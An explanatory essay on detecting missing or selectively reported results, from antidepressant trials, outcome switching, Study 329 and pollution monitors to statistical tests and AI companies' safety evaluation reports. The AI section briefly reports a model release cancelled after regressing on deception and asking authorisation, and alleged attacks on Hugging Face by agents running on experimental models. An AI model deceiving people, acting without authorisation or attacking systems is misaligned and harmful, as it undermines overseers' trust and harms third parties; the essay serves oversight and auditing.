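Suppose a trial's plan names the depression score after eight weeks as the primary outcome, and the drug does no better than placebo on it. The company might publish nothing, so the whole trial is missing. It might publish a paper on sleep and side effects that leaves out the eight-week score. Or it might open the paper with a favourable result on a less important measure and conclude that the drug works, which presents a negative trial as a positive one. Searching for publications reveals only the missing trial. To detect the other two problems, someone has to compare the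 paper with the plan.

### Antidepressants

Turner and colleagues applied this method to 74 trials of 12 antidepressants in 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive and 24 negative. It considered the other 12 questionable, for instance because the drug missed the primary outcome but did well on several secondary ones.

| FDA's verdict | Paper agrees with the FDA | Paper reads as positive anyway | No paper found | Total |
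|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | – | 1 | 38 |
| Questionable | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Negative | 3 | 5 | 16 | 24 |

The published papers covered 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA judged 51% of the trials in its files to be positive. Of the 11 papers that conflicted with the FDA's judgment, nine omitted the disappointing primary result and two gave it less prominence than a more favorable one.

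The omissions also made the drugs look more effective. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's effect as the difference between the average results on drug and placebo, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients' results vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The average effect was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, or 32% higher. For individual drugs, the effect in the journals was 11% to 69% higher.

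In the FDA's data, the average effect was 0.31 across all the trials and 0.37 across the published ones, so leaving out the unpublished trials accounts for that increase. The papers reported an average of 0.41 for the same published trials, and this further increase comes from differences between the papers' results and the FDA's.

A short calculation shows why dropping negative trials inflates an average even if the drug works. Many reports gave no averages or standard deviations, so Turner and colleagues calculated the effect size *g* from the test statistic *t* and the number of patients in each group:

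*g* = *t* × √(1/*n*(drug) + 1/*n*(placebo))

With 75 patients in each group, a result is statistically significant when *t* reaches about 1.98, which corresponds to an effect size (*g*) of about 0.32. A drug with a true effect of 0.31 would therefore miss significance by chance in about half of such trials. If only the significant trials were published, their average effect would be about 0.45, because the trials that underestimated the effect would be left out. A negative trial is thus weak evidence that a drug does nothing, and all 12 drugs did beat placebo when Turner and colleagues combined the FDA's data.

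This is publication bias, the distortion that arises when a study's result affects whether it is published. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld negative trials or journals had rejected them. They also excluded papers that covered several trials, so they probably counted some published trials as unpublished.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison in a follow-up covering 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged 15 of the trials positive, and all 15 appeared in print as positive. Of the other 15, seven (47%) appeared with their disappointing results plainly stated. For the older drugs, the follow-up puts that figure at 4 of 37 (11%), while the original paper had 3 of 36. Inflation of the average effect halved, from 0.10 for the older drugs to 0.05 for the newer ones.

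All eight badly reported trials involved two of the four drugs. Five trials of vilazodone and one of desvenlafaxine had no paper. Two more negative trials of desvenlafaxine appeared only in a single paper that pooled them and reported a significant benefit. Pooling alone would not have produced that result. Turner and colleagues pooled the same trials using the planned analysis and found a non-significant effect of 0.10. The published paper had used a different method for patients who dropped out, and it did not give the separate results until the fifth page of its results section. An overseer who compared only the outcomes, and not the analysis, could have missed the change in method.

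The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. A company tends to have one publication strategy for all its trials of a drug, so 30 trials of four drugs represent far fewer than 30 independent decisions. New laws and journal rules on registering trials may explain much of the change, though lawsuits and bad publicity were also pushing companies to improve.

### Outcome switching

Outcome switching means reporting different measures from those named before a trial began, without saying so. It matters because trials with many measures often produce a significant difference by luck. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of producing a significant difference on any one measure, the chance of at least one among 14 independent measures is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%. Measures in real trials tend to move together, so the true chance is lower, but researchers who can choose their outcomes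 afterwards can still make a useless drug look effective.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each trial, they looked for a plan dated before it started. If none was public, they used the registry entry, or its last version from before the start if someone had edited it. They did not object to changes that a paper declared. CONSORT, a widely used guideline on reporting trials, allows researchers to change outcomes if the paper says so and gives the reasons.

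Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had undeclared discrepancies between their plans and the published papers. The plans named 97 primary outcomes, 19 of which were missing from the papers, and 818 secondary outcomes, 367 of which were missing. The papers also included 365 new outcomes without identifying them as new.

The 87% includes minor lapses, and Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether a switch made the treatment look better, so the figure is not the share of trials with misleading conclusions. They cite an earlier review in which eight studies had examined that question, and switching favoured significant results in half the trials.

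The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. *The Lancet* printed most of its letters, after an average delay of 150 days, while the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* put all of theirs online. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* said they lacked space to report every planned outcome, which is hard to reconcile with an average of more than five undeclared extra outcomes per trial. The *New England Journal* also said that interested readers could compare the paper with the plan themselves, a task that took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial.

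Editors at *Annals* argued more convincingly that planned outcomes are sometimes "suboptimal or wrong" and that registry entries can be vague or out of date. Both points are fair, but neither justifies hiding a change from readers.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in a companion paper also called *COMPare*, analysed replies from 20 teams of trial researchers. Some said that other issues mattered more, or that their changes had not affected the main result. One team, which had tested drugs for high blood pressure, replied that it had settled its outcomes before unblinding, when researchers learn which patients received which treatment. If so, the team could not have chosen outcomes based on how each treatment performed. But it should still have declared any change made after the trial began, and the trial had conflicting lists of planned outcomes in different places. Other researchers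 based their defence on plans that nobody outside could read.

### Study 329

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) relied on a similar document in Study 329, a trial of its antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in 275 adolescents. A 2001 journal article by Martin Keller and colleagues concluded that the drug was safe and effective in adolescents. In *Restoring Study 329*, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the trial according to its original plan and concluded that the drug was neither safe nor effective in this group.

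The plan named two primary and six secondary outcomes, and paroxetine did not significantly beat placebo on any of them. Scores on the main depression scale fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. The plan treated a difference of 4 points as large enough to matter to patients. The only significant results in the 2001 article came from four outcomes not in the plan. GSK stated in its internal report that these outcomes belonged to an analysis plan written about two months before unblinding. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for evidence of that analysis plan but did not receive any.

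The internal report was a clinical study report, a long document that a company prepares for regulators, containing the trial's plan and detailed tables of results. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* describes a German analysis in which such reports gave complete information on 90% of the items needed to judge a trial, compared with 51% for registry reports and 46% for journal articles.

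For Study 329, the clinical study report's figures on effectiveness matched the reanalysis, so anyone who had the report and the plan could have found the negative result. The figures on harm were less settled:

| Source | Adverse events, paroxetine | Adverse events, placebo | Suicidal or self-harming patients, paroxetine | Suicidal or self-harming patients, placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 journal article | 265 | 207 | 5 | 1 |
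| GSK's clinical study report | 338 | 277 | 7 | 1 |
| 2015 reanalysis | 481 | 330 | 11 | 2 |

Part of the increase comes from different counting rules. The article left out events that affected fewer than 5% of patients, and the reanalysis included the period when patients were coming off the drug. Labels also mattered because the article and GSK's report mostly described suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability", which a reader could easily take for moodiness.

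Le Noury and colleagues also checked whether GSK's report included the adverse events that doctors had recorded on patients' forms. The report missed 23 of the 159 events recorded for 31 paroxetine patients and a similar share, 10 of 77, in the placebo group. Because the shares were similar, careless copying could explain the missing events as well as selective omission could.

Access to these records came in stages over more than a decade. New York's attorney general sued GSK in 2004, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data on paroxetine in children, according to *Sharing Individual Participant Data within the Context of the Trial Reporting System*. GSK agreed in a lawsuit that year to post details of all its trials online, according to Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012) in *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*. In 2013 a group of researchers asked GSK to correct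 the published account of Study 329. GSK did not offer to, and said the article reflected its authors' "honestly-held views". Le Noury and colleagues then submitted a plan for their own analysis, and GSK approved the plan.

After negotiation, GSK released about 77,000 pages of patient forms, but only through a remote desktop so awkward that effectively only one person could read them. The team read the forms of 93 patients, concentrating on those who had left the trial or become suicidal, and found that at least 1,000 pages were missing.

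Le Noury and colleagues disclosed that one of them was an expert witness for people suing GSK over paroxetine and that a law firm had paid another for work on a class action about Study 329. In their reanalysis, they classified adverse events without knowing which treatment each patient had received, but they accept that other researchers might classify some of the suicidal cases differently. Their finding on effectiveness is more secure because it rests on the plan and on figures that match GSK's own.

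The journal has still not retracted the article. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting Paxil for adolescents. The journal attached its first warning to the article in September 2025, shortly after a lawyer sued the journal's owner and publisher (Retraction Watch, *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*, 2025). A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 without ruling on the science, and the journal's review was still open in April (Retraction Watch, *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*, 2026).

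### Gaps in the reference lists

The FDA's files cover trials that a company used to seek approval, so they are a poor guide to trials run after a drug went on sale. Turner and colleagues looked only at drugs and doses that the FDA had approved, which excludes every antidepressant that failed to reach the market. Public registries cover more trials, but comparing them with the published literature cannot reveal a trial that was neither registered nor published.

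Registry entries can also be too vague to test, as when one lists "depression" as an outcome without naming a scale or a date. Late edits can make an entry match the paper, so an overseer who reads only the current version may see no discrepancy. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps earlier versions that show these edits, but they don't help if the entry was vague from the start. An overseer could then read the full plan written before the trial, but only 29 of the 67 trials that Goldacre and colleagues checked had one available to outsiders.

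Regulators' files may be closed, or may not contain the full reports. Doshi and colleagues met both problems when they reviewed oseltamivir, the flu drug that Roche sells as Tamiflu. Governments had stockpiled it partly because of an analysis suggesting it reduced complications and hospital admissions. Only two of the ten company trials in that analysis had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*.

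Roche promised in December 2009 to release full reports on the ten trials within days. It supplied about 3,200 pages, only part of the reports, and over the next year and a half gave several reasons for withholding the rest. It questioned the reviewers' independence, told them they already had all the detail they needed, and said assessing detailed data was a job for regulators. An earlier offer had come with a confidentiality agreement that would have barred the reviewers from revealing that the agreement existed.

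A freedom-of-information request to the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, produced tens of thousands more pages. But for at least 15 trials, the agency did not have the full reports either, apparently because it had never asked Roche for them. Doshi and colleagues add that regulators do not publish lists of the documents they hold, so researchers may not know what to request.

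## Statistical signs that results are missing

Researchers could identify the unpublished antidepressant trials because the FDA had files on them. Many overseers lack such files and even the two partial lists that capture-recapture requires. They can still look for signs of omission in the results they have, because omitting results based on what they show changes the pattern among those that remain.

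Suppose many teams test a treatment whose true effect is 0.20. Each team's estimate has a standard error of 0.15, which means that chance typically moves it about that far from the truth. Only estimates more than 1.96 standard errors above zero appear in print, so the cutoff is 1.96 × 0.15 = 0.294. The chance that an estimate clears it is

1 − Φ((0.294 − 0.20) / 0.15) = 1 − Φ(0.627) ≈ 0.265,

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. About 27% of the studies appear. With φ for the height of the normal curve, their average is

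0.20 + 0.15 × φ(0.627) / 0.265 ≈ 0.39.

That is nearly twice the true effect.

### Funnel plots and Egger's regression

The same filter hardly affects large studies, which have small standard errors:

| Standard error | Share of studies published | Average published effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98% | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 52% | 0.28 |
| 0.15 | 27% | 0.39 |
| 0.20 | 17% | 0.50 |

A funnel plot shows each study as a point, with its estimated effect on one axis and its standard error on the other. Without selection, small studies scatter more widely than large ones around the same average, so the points form a symmetrical funnel. When selection removes small studies with low estimates, one side of the funnel is thin.

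Egger's regression tests for this with a straight line:

estimate = *a* + *b* × standard error.

Dividing both sides by the standard error gives the usual form of the test, *z* = *b* + *a* / standard error, where *z* is the estimate divided by its standard error. *b* should be zero if nobody selected the results and small and large studies measure the same effects on average.

Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, warn against treating *a*, the line's prediction for a perfectly precise study, as the effect with the selection removed, because the true relationship is curved. A line through the four averages in the table, weighted equally, gives *a* = 0.09, less than half the true effect. A method called PEESE, which replaces the standard error with its square, gives 0.19. But if the true effect were zero, the straight line would correctly give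 0 and PEESE would give 0.12. A common compromise, PET-PEESE, uses the straight line to decide whether there is any effect and, if there is, PEESE to estimate its size.

Real differences between studies can produce the same slope. If small trials enrol sicker patients, who benefit more from the treatment, small trials will show larger effects even when no results are missing. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, tells its reviewers not to equate a lopsided funnel with publication bias.

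A symmetrical funnel plot doesn't prove that no results are missing, especially when there are few studies. *Tele–Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for the Treatment of Diabetes-Related Distress* pooled fewer than ten trials for each of its four outcomes, and Egger's test found no significant asymmetry for any of them. The review rightly warned against relying on these results, because the test usually requires at least ten studies.

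### Trim-and-fill

Trim-and-fill is meant to restore the thin side of the funnel. The reviewer estimates from the asymmetry how many studies are missing, removes that many of the most extreme studies from the full side, and recalculates the centre. The reviewer repeats these steps until the estimated number stops changing, then puts the removed studies back, adds a mirror image of each across the centre, and averages all the studies, real and invented. If the centre is 0.30 and a study at 0.70 has no counterpart, the reviewer adds an invented study at −0.10.

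This method works if a funnel plot of all the studies would be symmetrical and the missing studies are the most extreme ones on one side. A significance filter breaks the second condition, since it removes estimates just below the cutoff as well as very low ones. If small studies really have larger effects, the method will add studies that never existed. Even when the corrected average is about right, the added points don't reconstruct particular missing studies.

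### Selection models

A selection model describes the filter directly. Andrews and Kasy write the distribution of published results as

*f*(*z*) = *p*(*z*) × *f*\*(*z*) / E[*p*],

where *f*\*(*z*) is the distribution of all results, published or not, *p*(*z*) is the chance that a result of size *z* gets published, and E[*p*] is the average of that chance. Outsiders can see only *f*(*z*), so they need something else to separate the filter from the results that went into it.

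Replications can show how strongly journals favor significant results. Suppose researchers repeat a set of published experiments at the same sample size and report every repeat. Without selection, pairs with a significant original and a nonsignificant repeat should be as common as the reverse. If journals prefer significant results, the first kind of pair will be more common, and the ratio between the two counts shows how much more likely significant results were to be published. Using data from large replication projects in psychology and experimental economics, Andrews and Kasy estimated that significant results were over 30 times more likely to be published than nonsignificant ones.

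Their other approach needs only the published studies. Without selection, the results of small studies should look like those of large studies with extra noise, provided true effects do not depend on study size. In research on minimum wages, they estimated that findings of significant job losses were about three times as likely to be published as nonsignificant findings. In research on deworming and children's weight, they estimated that significant findings were less likely to be published than nonsignificant ones, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no selection.

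These ratios can be used to estimate roughly how many results are missing. Suppose a record has 60 significant results and four nonsignificant ones, and the model estimates that a nonsignificant result was a tenth as likely to appear as a significant one. There were then about 40 nonsignificant results originally, so about 36 are missing. This count assumes that every significant result appeared. If the record-keeper also threw away half of all the results at random, the proportions would stay the same and the model could not detect the loss.

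With few studies, a selection model can barely distinguish a real effect from none. In the opening example, the published average is 0.39. If the treatment did nothing, only 2.5% of studies would clear the cutoff, but their average would still be 0.35. The average of ten published studies has a standard error of about 0.024, so the 0.04 gap between these averages could easily be due to chance.

Wrong assumptions can cause larger errors than small samples. In *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection*, Schimmack (2026) simulated studies with an average true effect of zero and removed half of the nonsignificant results. The true effects did not follow the normal distribution that the usual model assumes, and the chance of removal varied gradually instead of jumping at the significance cutoff. The model estimated that nonsignificant results were more likely to appear than significant ones, and its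 correction raised the average effect from 0.13 to 0.17, further from the true average of zero.

### P-curve

P-curve discards the nonsignificant results, so it doesn't have to model them. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no effect. Significant p-values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.05 when there is no effect, but cluster near 0 when there is one.

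To combine *K* significant results, the analyst divides each p-value by 0.05, converts it to a normal score and adds up the scores:

*S* = (1/√*K*) × Σ Φ⁻¹(*pᵢ* / 0.05).

The combined p-value is Φ(*S*). Five results with p = 0.01 each give a score of −0.84, so *S* is −1.88 and the combined p-value is 0.03. Selective reporting would then be unlikely to explain all five results. This does not show whether any results are missing, since a treatment can work and its maker can still hide the failed trials.

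The test can also mislead because a significant result means only that at least one of the studies had a real effect, as Morey and Davis-Stober (2025) explain in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*. They also cite earlier work showing that the original version failed to detect researchers who ran several tests and reported only the smallest p-value. The result also depends on which studies are included. One p-curve of 34 studies gave no good evidence that expansive postures change people's behaviour and hormones, while another that added 21 studies gave clear evidence.

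Morey and Davis-Stober recommend abandoning the p-curve tests. They object, among other things, that a single p-value just under 0.05 can cancel out several very strong results, and that making one study stronger can weaken the combined result. Simonsohn, one of p-curve's developers, accepts in *P-curve works in practice* (2025) that both can happen but considers them rare. In his simulations, slightly strengthening every study weakened the combined result in at most 2.8% of runs. Adding a p-value of 0.04988 reduced the test's power, its chance of detecting a real effect, by no more than 5 percentage points.

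That defence of the basic test is reasonable, but p-curve's estimate of average power is harder to defend. According to *Is z-curve just another p-curve* (2026), it implied that 91% of the studies in a large psychology project should replicate, but only 36% did. Simonsohn blames this kind of error on a few studies with extremely high power, not on variation between studies in general. Either way, an overseer would need to check for such studies before relying on the estimate.

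### Which method to use

Schimmack compared six tests for missing results across 5,184 simulated conditions. In the conditions with selection, about 70% of nonsignificant results were missing. None of the tests reached 80% power on average. The two best were a selection model and z-curve. Z-curve uses the significant results to estimate what share of all tests should have been significant, then compares that estimate with the share in the record. For example, if 100 studies each have a 50% chance of significance and half of the nonsignificant ones disappear, the record will have about 50 significant results out of 75, or 67% instead of 50%.

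| Simulated studies | Selection model's power | Z-curve's power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 studies, no false positives, sharp cutoff | 77% | 43% |
| 100 studies, no false positives, gradual selection | 37% | 46% |
| 100 studies, 40% of significant results false, gradual selection | 7% | 5% |
| 1,000 studies, 40% of significant results false, gradual selection | 10% | 27% |

In the last two cases, a test that finds nothing gives almost no reassurance, so Schimmack recommends estimating how much could be missing. Z-curve's 95% confidence intervals for that amount included the true figure 97% of the time, compared with only about half the time for the selection model's. For research on social priming, the theory that subtle cues change people's behaviour, the selection model's interval allowed for up to 49% of nonsignificant results being missing, and z-curve's for up to 86%.

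Other methods correct the average effect for missing results. Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025), in *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, tested the main ones on simulated data from four earlier studies. Almost all of them found nonexistent effects so often that a significant corrected effect was weak evidence of a real one. The exception was RoBMA, which fits many selection models and funnel regressions and gives more weight to those that fit the data better. *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) also reports smaller errors for a version of RoBMA than for PET-PEESE or selection models alone.

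Schimmack and Bartoš each helped develop the methods that did well in their own comparisons. Bartoš and colleagues warn that developers tend to choose simulations that suit a new method, but reduced this problem by using other researchers' simulations. For now, a selection model is a sensible choice for closely similar studies with a sharp cutoff. Z-curve suits a large and varied literature, preferably with more than 300 significant results. RoBMA is the best-supported method for estimating an average effect.

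In real data the true answer is unknown, so the choice of method can decide the conclusion. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) found that the estimated amount of bias depended heavily on which correction was used. It also describes a worst-case estimate, which uses only the results that selection would not favour. In the opening example, the studies below the cutoff average 0.13, so an overseer who could see a fair sample of them would have a cautious estimate, below the true 0.20, without knowing how strong the filter was.

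### Bunching just above a threshold

A sharp cutoff can also cause a jump in the number of published results at that point. If the chance of publication triples at *z* = 1.96, there should be about three times as many published results just above the cutoff as just below it. The caliper test compares these two counts. A narrow band around the cutoff may contain too few results to compare, while in a wide band the counts can differ for reasons other than selective publication. The test also cannot detect results missing from elsewhere in the range.

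The same reasoning applies to any threshold that matters to a record-keeper, such as the line between profit and loss. *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses* (Burgstahler and Dichev, 1997) found unusually few companies with small losses and unusually many with small profits. It also found unusually few with small decreases in earnings from the previous year and unusually many with small increases. The paper concluded that companies manage their reported earnings to avoid losses and decreases.

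Critics have argued that some of the gap comes from how researchers handle the data. To compare companies of different sizes, researchers often divide earnings by market value. Companies with losses tend to have lower market values, so the division moves their losses further from zero and can leave fewer small losses in the data. The choice of which companies to include can have a similar effect. Later researchers defended the original explanation by removing the parts of earnings that managers can most easily adjust and finding no jump in what remained. That is good evidence that managers contribute to the bunching, though not that they cause all of it.

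Even deliberate bunching need not involve an omission. A company can turn a small loss into a small profit by leaving an invoice out of its books, but also by postponing an advertising campaign. If a smooth curve predicts that 100 companies will report small profits and 150 do, about 50 may have turned a loss into a profit, but the pattern does not show which ones.

### Pollution monitors that go silent

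State and local governments in the United States run the monitors that determine whether their own air meets federal limits. Counties that exceed the limits face expensive controls on factories. A monitor can usually miss up to 25% of its required samples each quarter, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ignores the missing days. An overseer can see from the calendar which days are missing, so it only needs to find out whether someone chose those days.

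*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) starts with a monitor in Jersey City that stopped for 13 days in September 2013. It stopped three days before officials closed lanes to the George Washington Bridge in an act of political revenge, causing huge traffic jams. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction.

To test for a wider pattern, Mu and colleagues used the local government's public pollution alerts, which are based on its own forecasts, to identify when it expected bad air. They compared how often the monitor recorded data within three days of each of 21 alerts with how often it did so 11 to 30 days before and after. The usual rate was 88%. It was 10.1 percentage points lower near alerts and 28.6 points lower on the day of the alert. The drop on alert days is equivalent to about six extra missing days across the 21 alerts.

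They then repeated the calculation 5,000 times, each time replacing the alerts with 21 random dates. Only 1.4% of these placebo runs produced a difference as large in either direction. This test does not rely on normal distributions, which would be risky to assume with so few alerts.

The test flagged about 159 (11.7%) of 1,359 monitors with data from 2004 to 2015, using a 5% significance level. If alerts made no difference, chance alone would produce about 68. The excess came from monitors that recorded less around alerts. Flagged monitors were concentrated in 14 metropolitan areas, including Phoenix, where the test flagged 23 of 86. They were also more common in counties that exceeded federal limits, which had the most to gain from not recording bad days.

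Mu and colleagues used other monitors within 20 miles to estimate 38.6% of the missing fine-particle readings. At flagged monitors, about 23% of the missing days would have been above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the federal limit for the annual average. Pollution tended to be worse on missing days than on recorded days at flagged monitors, but not at unflagged monitors.

Power cuts, staff shortages and calibration all cause innocent gaps. Bad weather might cause both pollution and equipment failures, but models using weather data could not predict which days would be missing. EPA officials suggested that local agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance before a pollution episode to prepare for it. Mu and colleagues reply that such maintenance would have made the monitors miss the peak. That is a good reason to reschedule the maintenance, but it does not show that anyone intended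 to miss the peak.

Satellites can provide a check that local governments do not control. In *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021), satellite data showed worse air on unmonitored days in places that had to take readings only every sixth day. Local governments there could submit every required reading and still give a misleading picture, because pollution fell temporarily on monitored days.

The EPA officials agreed that it was worth telling local agencies when their data looked different from everyone else's. Chance could account for more than two fifths of the flags, so a flag justifies a request for the monitor's maintenance logs but not an accusation. Similarly, an overseer with a filtered set of studies can correct the misleading 0.39 to something near 0.20 if the assumptions about the filter are right, but needs a source outside the published results to identify a missing study or learn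 what it found.

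## Finding what AI companies' evaluation reports leave out

AI companies do not register their safety tests the way drug companies register trials, so readers of a system card have no ready-made list of tests to check it against. They can build a partial list from what the company promised to test, what it reported last time, what outside evaluators say they tested, and what a reporting standard recommends.

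### Building the list

A company's promises are mostly in its safety framework, the document that sets out which risks it will assess and how it will respond to them. It helps to copy each commitment word for word, because a paraphrase can lose the difference between "we will publish" and "we may publish". Many commitments are too vague to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because the thresholds used words like "severe" without a measurable definition. Companies also revise their frameworks, so the reader needs a dated copy from before the model's release.

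Readers can find tests that have disappeared by comparing a model's card with the card for the company's previous model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) criticised one leading company because its latest risk assessment had no human uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much a model improves people's performance on a task. Dropping a test can be reasonable. If every recent model gets nearly full marks, the test no longer distinguishes between them, and the company can explain that in a sentence.

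Outside evaluators sometimes publish their own accounts. If one reports testing a model's hacking skills and the card contains no such result, the missing result goes on the list. But these accounts can lack detail. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, scored 20 evaluation reports by developers and outside evaluators from 0 to 2 on how fully they covered various subjects. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for the access and resources they had and 0.15 for who selected and paid them.

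The reader then looks for each item in the card and marks it as reported, partly reported, explained or absent. Suppose a company promised in its framework to test whether the model helps novices make biological weapons. If the card gives the score and the method, the test is marked as reported. If it gives only a verdict, such as "below our threshold", the test is partly reported. If the company withheld the result and gave a reason, the test is marked as explained, even if the reason is weak. If the card doesn't mention the test, it is marked as absent, though the company may never have run it. Each mark needs a date because companies sometimes add results later.

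### What a reported test can leave out

A card can include a test but omit the most important results from it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard of 28 items for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities. Several of them help to expose omissions:

| What the report should include | What it can expose |
|---|---|
| The scores that would indicate a dangerous capability, and whether the company set them before testing | A threshold that moved after a bad result |
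| The number of questions used and, if the full test has more, how the company chose them | Dropped questions |
| The version of the model tested, and how its abilities differ from the released version's | Results from a weaker version |
| The safeguards active during the test, and any attempts to get around them | A low score caused by refusals |
| Average or maximum scores, the margin of error and the number of runs | A conclusion based on one lucky run |
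| Results under other testing conditions, or a statement that there were none | Conditions that produced more dangerous answers |
| Human experts' scores, or the reason for leaving them out | A model that outperforms experts |
| The evidence that would have changed the conclusion, and any notable disagreement about it | Dissent among the people who interpreted the results |

Safeguards can greatly lower a model's score. Suppose a model with its safeguards off answers 45 of 50 dangerous questions correctly. With them on, it refuses 40 questions and answers nine of the other ten correctly. A model card that gives only the second score, 18%, makes the model seem to lack dangerous knowledge, although anyone who gets around the safeguards could get correct answers to 90% of the questions. McCaslin and colleagues therefore recommend testing models both with and without safeguards.

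Some model versions never get a card because the company never releases them. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* that OpenAI cancelled the model's October 2026 release after it regressed on deception and on asking for authorisation. The news came from a Wall Street Journal interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems.

Unreleased versions of a model can cause harm. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July 2026. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while experimenting. If that is right, tests of a released model with its safeguards on would be a poor guide to the danger from models the company runs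 internally.

A report can get full marks under the standard and still leave out runs the company discarded, because it must give the number of runs behind its published statistics but not the number started. If a model completes a dangerous task in 2 of 12 runs and the company discards those 2 as technical faults, the company can report 0 successes in 10 runs. Readers should look for the number of runs started, the number counted, and the reason for any difference.

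STREAM covers only the tests in a report, so it can't reveal a test that the company left out altogether. To find one, readers still need the company's promises, its earlier reports and the outside evaluators' accounts.

### Three company reports from 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the standard. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available. Two researchers independently assessed most of the tests, and the companies' safety teams had a chance to object.

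Of the 23 items that applied, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. The reports covered any single test much less completely. The best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23 items at least partly, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. OpenAI's reporting met 11 of 20 items for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

None of the reports included an example question or a full account of elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and repeated attempts that testers use to get the best performance out of a model. None specified what results would have led the company to a different conclusion about the model's capabilities.

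Some omissions changed how dangerous a model looked. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its own earlier models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is uneven because the experts took a harder version of the test than the model did.

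OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's developer later ran a harder version, in which the model has to find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version did not show this improvement in a dangerous skill. OpenAI had disclosed which version it used, and the developer published its recommended method only after the o3 report, so this looks like a limitation of the test rather than an attempt at concealment.

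The three reports came out before the standard, so the companies were not trying to meet it. Reed and colleagues helped write the standard, and they accept that others might score the reports differently.

### Forms that show the blanks

A standard form shows readers which questions were left unanswered. The *Evaluation Cards* proposal includes a question about unreported runs on earlier versions, and it comes with a public tool that collects published results and shows which details are missing. The tool covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). About 96.5% of the results lacked at least one setting that an outsider would need to repeat the test.

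The tool had results from both the developer and an outside party for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. In these, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Most results can't be compared this way, because 98.2% of all combinations had results from only one party.

The tool fills in its fields from published sources, so it can show that a published score is missing a setting, but not that a company ran a test and published nothing. A link to a plan registered before the test would help readers check a developer's answer about unreported runs, but the field for that link was empty for every benchmark.

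Blanks can also be ambiguous. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a separate proposal with a confusingly similar name, includes a sample card for the model Qwen3-4B-Base with "N.A." in every safety field. This could mean that nobody ran a safety test, or that someone ran one but didn't report it. Separate entries for "not run" and "run but not reported" would fix this.

### Publishing the best of many variants

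A company can also mislead readers by testing many variants of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported this practice on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by which of two anonymous answers users prefer. Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

Suppose all 27 variants are equally good and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed. The chance that every score is less than *x* standard errors above the true value is Φ(*x*)^27. Setting this to one half gives the median for the highest score:

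Φ(*x*) = 0.5^(1/27) ≈ 0.975, so *x* ≈ 1.95.

The highest score's average is slightly larger, about 2.00 standard errors. If the standard error is 10 rating points, the company can expect to publish a score about 20 points too high without improving the model.

| Equally good variants tested | Average luck in the best score, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
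| 27 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Variants usually differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead may be real. The company can find out how much by retesting the winner on fresh data. It can then publish only the second score, which has no bias from the selection.

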